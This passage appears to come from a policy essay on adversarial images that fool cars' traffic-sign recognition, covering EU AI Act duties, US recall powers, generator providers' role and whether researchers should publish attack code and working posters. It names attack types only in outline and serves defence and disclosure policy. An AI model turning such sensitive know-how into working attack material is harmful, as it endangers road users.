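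Hamon and Junklewitz wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Article 15 of the act, as adopted in 2024, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems must address where appropriate. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which the act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. However, the European Commission must take requirements such as those in Article 15 into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws.

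The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that this year's amendments moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses, including some biometric identification, so Article 15 may affect surveillance before it affects cars. A camera that only detects people may fall outside the list. The important date for carmakers is whenever the Commission writes the vehicle rules.

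In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance asks carmakers to consider altered road signs and inputs that trigger false positives in machine learning. A recall can cover how a car responds to signs. Tesla recalled 54,000 cars that rolled through stop signs, according to a report linked by The Drive. That fault was in the cars' own driving, and a false stop that occurs only when someone puts up a special poster would be harder to classify as a defect.

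Companies that offer image generators have few duties that bear on this risk and few good ways to reduce it. A request for a stop sign in an odd colour looks the same whether it comes from an illustrator or an attacker. The AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated images, but cars don't check for these marks, which may not survive printing anyway. Many generators also run on the user's own computer, where no company can refuse a prompt. Carmakers can test their systems against many adversarial images and change how the car responds to all of them, so they can reasonably be expected to bear most of the responsibility.

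### Disclosure and published attack data

Carmakers can only act on these findings if researchers tell them. Wang and colleagues did so under an agreement not to name the models they had tested. Zimmer and colleagues reported the infrared attack to Mercedes, Tesla and the camera-system supplier Mobileye, and to the image-sensor makers Sony and OnSemi. Telling the sensor makers was sensible because part of the weakness is in the camera hardware, and a carmaker may not be able to remove it with a software update.

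Zimmer and colleagues then published their code and infrared photographs of traffic signs, along with a detection method that reached an F1 score of up to 99% (F1 combines precision and recall). Releasing a defence with the attack gives manufacturers a starting point, but they still need time to test it.

Releasing the NDDA pictures probably did little harm, because anyone can generate similar ones. The public dataset also allowed Xing and colleagues to show that the pictures work much less well in road scenes. Without such releases, outsiders have to take the original success rates on trust. Hamon and Junklewitz spent much of their effort on settings that the GRAPHITE paper left out. They recommend standard libraries of attacks so that security analysts can test systems properly.

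The plan by Ma and colleagues to publish DiffSign's code and images is harder to judge. It would help an independent team check the results on other cars, but the finished images would also spare an attacker all the difficult work. Ma and colleagues could publish the code but share print-quality copies of the posters that fooled production cars only with manufacturers and established research groups. A skilled attacker could still use the code to make new posters, but people who can only print a file would not have one already shown to work.
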